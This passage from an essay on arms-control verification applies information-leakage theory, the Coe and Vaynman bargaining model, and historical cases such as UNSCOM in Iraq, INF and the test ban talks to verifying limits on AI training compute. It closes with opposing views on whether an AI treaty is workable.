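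No filter can bring that figure down. If *C* is the fact the agreement must reveal, *S* is the secret, and the verifier can work out *C* from the channel's output *O*, then

I(*S*; *O*) ≥ I(*S*; *C*).

The right-hand side depends on the rule and the world, not on the channel's design. The parties can reduce it only by changing the rule, for example by raising the threshold so fewer runs need a declaration.

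Sometimes the evidence inspectors need is itself secret, as with the locations of military bases. A state could commit to a complete list of its bases and reveal only the ones that inspectors choose to visit. This protects the other locations for a while, but a base, unlike a missile, can't be moved after a visit, so its location stays known. If a state had 40 bases and inspectors visited four new ones each year, they would know every location after ten years. This is less of a problem for large data centres because satellites can already find them.

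A request shows what the verifier suspects, and if the host refuses it, the refusal suggests what the host values. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a banned programme, and that a guilty state would refuse a particular request 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 69%. If an innocent state has other secrets at the site and would refuse 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%. An observer who doesn't know about the other secrets will overestimate the chance of guilt. The host could refuse some requests at random to make refusals less informative, but that would also help it hide a violation.

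### Dwork's result on outside knowledge

A treaty cannot limit what a government infers from its own sources, and a theorem about databases explains why a filter cannot fully make up for this. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal.

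In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone hears that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone reveals little, but the listener can look up the average and calculate Gross's exact height, even if she is not in the database.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave a fuller version of the proof. It constructs the damaging outside fact for any useful release:

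1. A useful release tells its readers something they could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data distils this unpredictable part into a string of bits, *r*, that looks random.
2. That person combines *r* with a secret, *y*, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If *y* is 1001 and *r* is 0101, the result is 1100.
3. The adversary receives 1100, which looks random and is useless alone.
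4. The adversary then reads the release, works out *r*, and combines it with 1100 to recover 1001.

The report on the two halls was a small example of this, with the satellite picture as the key. Adding noise to the release does not prevent the attack if the release stays roughly accurate, because the adversary can use error-correcting methods to recover the same *r*.

Encryption avoids the problem because an encrypted message is meant to be useless without the key, which an eavesdropper lacks. As Dwork points out, a database's user is both the intended reader and a possible adversary. The same is true of a verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs are consistent with the theorem because they guarantee secrecy only for what the statement being proved does not reveal.

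For an arms agreement, the theorem means that no disclosure specification can guarantee that a secret stays protected regardless of what else the rival knows. The parties have to say which outside sources they considered, and the guarantee covers only those sources.

The theorem does not show that a rival has the damaging outside fact. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived" and say that their result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. Whoever prepares this fact must know both the data and the secret. In an inspection this would be an insider, who could usually just tell the rival the secret. Ordinary facts, such as a satellite picture, can have the same effect by accident, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

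The theorem also does not imply that a narrow channel can unlock a large secret. For a secret of ℓ bits, the simpler version of the proof needs a release with at least 3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/ε) unpredictable bits, where ε measures how far *r* may fall short of true randomness. With ε at one in a thousand, an 80-bit audit session would be enough for a secret of about 20 bits only if nobody could predict any of the answers. A verdict that both sides are 99% sure of in advance would be nearly useless as a key.

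Dwork's alternative was differential privacy, which *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) describes as limiting the guarantee to information directly included in the data. The guarantee holds even against the extreme adversary in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), who knows every record except one, but it weakens quickly for groups. At ε = 0.1, where ε is now the privacy setting, 100 jobs together can shift the odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A compliance check is supposed to reveal something about a whole site, so differential privacy can hide a job but not the site's overall position.

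### How much leakage an agreement can survive

Some leakage is therefore certain, but states have signed agreements despite it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model how much is too much. In their model, state A monitors and state B may arm. They divide stakes worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before. A period goes as follows:

1. A either starts a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the stakes. The conflict can be a war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms race.
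2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. This costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone sees the new weapons.
4. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B is open.

Under an agreement, B does not arm and A offers it a better share. B must be likely enough to lose that share if it cheats. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement:

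δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *P*) − *k*.

Here *S* is what the two sides together save by keeping the agreement, *W* is B's value from conflict once B has armed, and *P* is B's value if A punishes it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

Monitoring must also be safe for B, which is the security requirement:

1 + δ*M* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*N*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

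*M* is what A could get by starting a conflict using what inspectors have learned, and *N* is B's value without an agreement. The terms after δ*M* are what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If these alternatives, plus the current period's stakes, are worth more than the value of peace over the whole future, on the right-hand side, no division of the stakes will satisfy both states.

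An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements interact. Let δ be 0.9, so peace is worth 10 in total. Without an agreement, the two states end up in a conflict worth 5.5 to A and 3.5 to B. Arming costs B 0.2, succeeds 10% of the time and raises B's conflict value to 8. If A can detect at least 14% of failed attempts with its own satellites and spies, the states need no inspections. Suppose A can detect only 5% alone but 50% with inspections.

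| What inspections reveal beyond compliance | A's value from conflict | B's value from conflict | Detection needed | Left side of the security requirement (limit 10) | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 5.5 | 3.5 | 14% | 9.3 | Yes |
| **Some weaknesses** | 6.0 | 3.0 | 20% | 9.8 | Yes |
| **Serious weaknesses** | 6.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 10.2 | No |

In the last row, inspections would catch cheating often enough, but B cannot safely admit the inspectors. The agreement fails once inspections improve A's conflict value by more than about 0.77. A filter that cut the improvement from 1.0 to 0.5 would make the agreement possible, even though half the leakage remained. Leakage also raises the detection rate A needs, because a state that would do better in conflict will offer less for compliance.

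If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some level of it would always support an agreement in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up until detection was nearly certain. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would not change the pattern, but a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain because a compliant state might be punished.

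Coe and Vaynman's appendix also helps in interpreting refusals. Without an agreement, B stays closed even though A already knows that B will arm. They explain that B is only protecting its position in a conflict, since it has no arming to conceal.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States could not confirm from outside that Iraq had done so. It had misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. Parts of that programme and most of the biological one became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

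Inspectors therefore needed close access, but Saddam's safety depended on the places they most needed to see. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman note that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

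Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and later reporting supported the accusation. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which ran most of the inspections, had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, UNSCOM neither knew of this nor benefited from it. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and decided it was worth taking.

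Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the stations apart. If the story is true, the technicians either missed the antennas or kept quiet about them. The antennas could have worked without altering the camera pictures, so checking the agreed output would not have revealed them. The inspected party therefore has to examine the equipment as well as what it sends.

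This was separate from an operation that UNSCOM's leaders did know about, in which scanners picked up the radio traffic Iraq used to hide its weapons work. The US government confirmed that one, as Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, noted. There was also a dispute over how Washington used the results. Gellman's *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*, from January 1999, reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime. A White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served that purpose, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

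Coe and Vaynman see a neutral monitor as one way to avoid the trade-off, because it could examine everything and report only whether a state complied. This can fail, as it did with UNSCOM, when the monitor borrows staff and equipment from governments with their own aims. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

The case fits the model's prediction that no agreement would be possible. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This claim is harder to establish because it assumes the United States would have accepted a disarmed Iraq with Saddam still in charge. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it was hiding intentions as well as vulnerabilities.

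### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections.

Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on military aircraft or army size required inspectors. Britain and France both thought such inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused to accept them at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France discovered what a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States similarly feared that Japan would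 learn how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

A modern filter might have helped Britain. Verifying an agreement on maximum stocks requires only confirming that a country is below the limit. Inspectors who counted Britain's stocks in person would also have learned how far below the limit they were, which Britain wanted to keep secret.

A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. When the two countries began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

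The talks that produced the INF Treaty in 1987 succeeded after the Americans narrowed their demand to one production site and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Separately, the Soviet political leadership changed its position because it decided that its generals were using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening it much.

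That second change complicates the test because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off is by what officials believed, and beliefs can change when leaders want an agreement. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a later work, *Enemies in Agreement*, which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Vaynman argues there that rivals become more willing to accept intrusive monitoring when political upheaval makes them less sure that the other side will cheat. The INF case fits both explanations, since better inspection methods and new Soviet leaders arrived at about the same time.

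### Three inspections or seven

The test ban talks are a harder case for the model because the two sides seemed so close. The West wanted to inspect the sites of tremors that might have been nuclear tests, and the positions moved several times:

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **August 1960** | 20 | 3 |
| **November 1961** | – | None |
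| **Autumn 1962** | 8 to 10, in private talks | 2 or 3 |
| **February 1963** | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| **July 1963** | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. A misunderstanding made things worse the following year. A Soviet minister claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept three inspections, as Dean recounted in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Dean told President Kennedy that the only number he had mentioned was between eight and ten, according to a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev published by The American Presidency Project.

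The American figure was flexible too. Official policy still called for ten inspections, but William Foster, a U.S. official, hinted to the Soviet side that the United States might compromise, and he thought six might do, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. The Western leaders later wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the department's *Editorial Note*, and the two sides turned to a ban without inspections.

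Seven inspections would have caught more cheating than three. Suppose seismologists could not explain 20 tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and an inspection of the right site always found proof. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of catching the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If five of the 20 were tests, the chances of catching at least one would be 60% and 92%. These figures are only illustrative, and a government would still have to judge whether a 35% chance is enough and whether the extra assurance is worth four more visits by possible spies.

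### The feedback loop

Daley regards both numbers, three and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley reports that Nancy Gallagher, in her history of nuclear verification, argues more broadly that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates, and evasion takes resources, so evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion. Within that range, political actors decide how much risk to tolerate.

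A dispute over cheating on a nuclear test ban shows how opponents of an agreement can use real uncertainty to argue against it. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but how much this helps a cheater depends on the rock, the construction work and the other traces the cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

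Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe, which leads each side to refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, better filtering should reduce domestic opposition, whereas Gallagher's account implies that opponents can respond by raising the standard for verification.

Daley thinks these problems feed one another in AI verification:

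1. The inspected party fears what a rival could infer, so it restricts access.
2. The verifier has less information and becomes less sure of compliance.
3. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Advances in AI can speed up the loop. Better analysis helps the verifier detect a forbidden run, but it also helps the verifier extract secrets from permitted data, so the inspected party assumes the verifier will extract them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the detection rate and A's value from conflict. Whether it makes an agreement easier to reach depends on which rises faster, and nobody has measured either for AI.

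The rule may also need revising, because more efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and some reasoning models gain abilities from extra computation after training. Each revision gives the parties a legitimate reason to reopen the question of access, which opponents of the agreement could exploit.

Daley argues for the loop from history and gives no equations to show when the demands would keep growing. The Iraq case resembles the loop closely. The United States kept asking for more access, Iraq resisted to protect the regime, and Washington took the resistance as a sign of guilt. In the INF talks, the loop reversed once the United States reduced its demand. Daley proposes that the parties slow the loop by testing monitoring systems together before they commit to positions, and by basing new demands for access on tested evidence. Scientists from many countries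 did this for two decades before the comprehensive test ban treaty, a pace far too slow for AI.

### Two views of an AI agreement

Ben Harack, the first author of the 2025 report on international AI verification, argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that new tools for privacy-preserving computation can ease the trade-off by letting a state prove compliance without showing its secrets to human inspectors. Harack thinks the secure hardware already on sale is probably good enough for commercial AI, but concedes that for state secrets it might be "foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China breaking it.

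Harack suggests handling that harder case in a neutral data centre, a highly secure building that both sides oversee. Computers there would check the inspected party's data against earlier commitments and run the compliance tests, much as in Cankaya's evaluation environment.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject international limits on AI altogether. They argue that China favours such limits because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so they expect it to benefit from anything that slows the leader.

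They also consider AI a poor subject for inspection, because the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign, and an inspector has nothing to count. They think computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity are what matter, and that none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China inputs such as advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. They cite estimates that these chokepoints will last five to ten years, and admit that current enforcement has gaps. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips.

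Some of this disagreement concerns facts that engineers can investigate:

| Point in dispute | What better filtering could do |
|---|---|
| **Would inspections expose secrets?** | Joint tests could show how much leaks, at least to the attackers and outside sources tested |
| **Could the equipment withstand a hostile state?** | Attacks by skilled teams could find flaws, but could not prove that none remain |
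| **Is there anything to inspect?** | A working system could show that inspectors can count training computation, but not that they can judge every use of a model |
| **Would China try to cheat?** | Nothing directly, though wider access could make detection more likely |
| **Would anyone punish a violation?** | Nothing, beyond providing clearer evidence |
| **Would limits help whichever country is behind?** | Nothing |

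Dodge and Hochberg have a strong case for their example, which concerns how people use a finished model. Daley's reference case concerns the size of training runs, and there are partial prototypes for checking those. Nobody has tested a complete system against a hostile state, so the evidence does not yet settle the matter.

Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that China would cheat, which they base mainly on its record on trade agreements, is less decisive than it sounds, because the Coe and Vaynman model already assumes that a state will cheat whenever cheating pays. But the model also depends on the verifier responding when it catches a violation. Dodge and Hochberg's account of the Versailles Treaty is more troubling, because the other governments knew that Germany was breaking its terms and lacked the will to enforce them.

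The argument about who benefits also applies to Daley's proposal, which is less demanding than the limits that Dodge and Hochberg oppose. Declaring large runs would not directly slow anyone down, but a country that expected its lead to become permanent would still lose by warning its rival, even through a channel that revealed nothing else.
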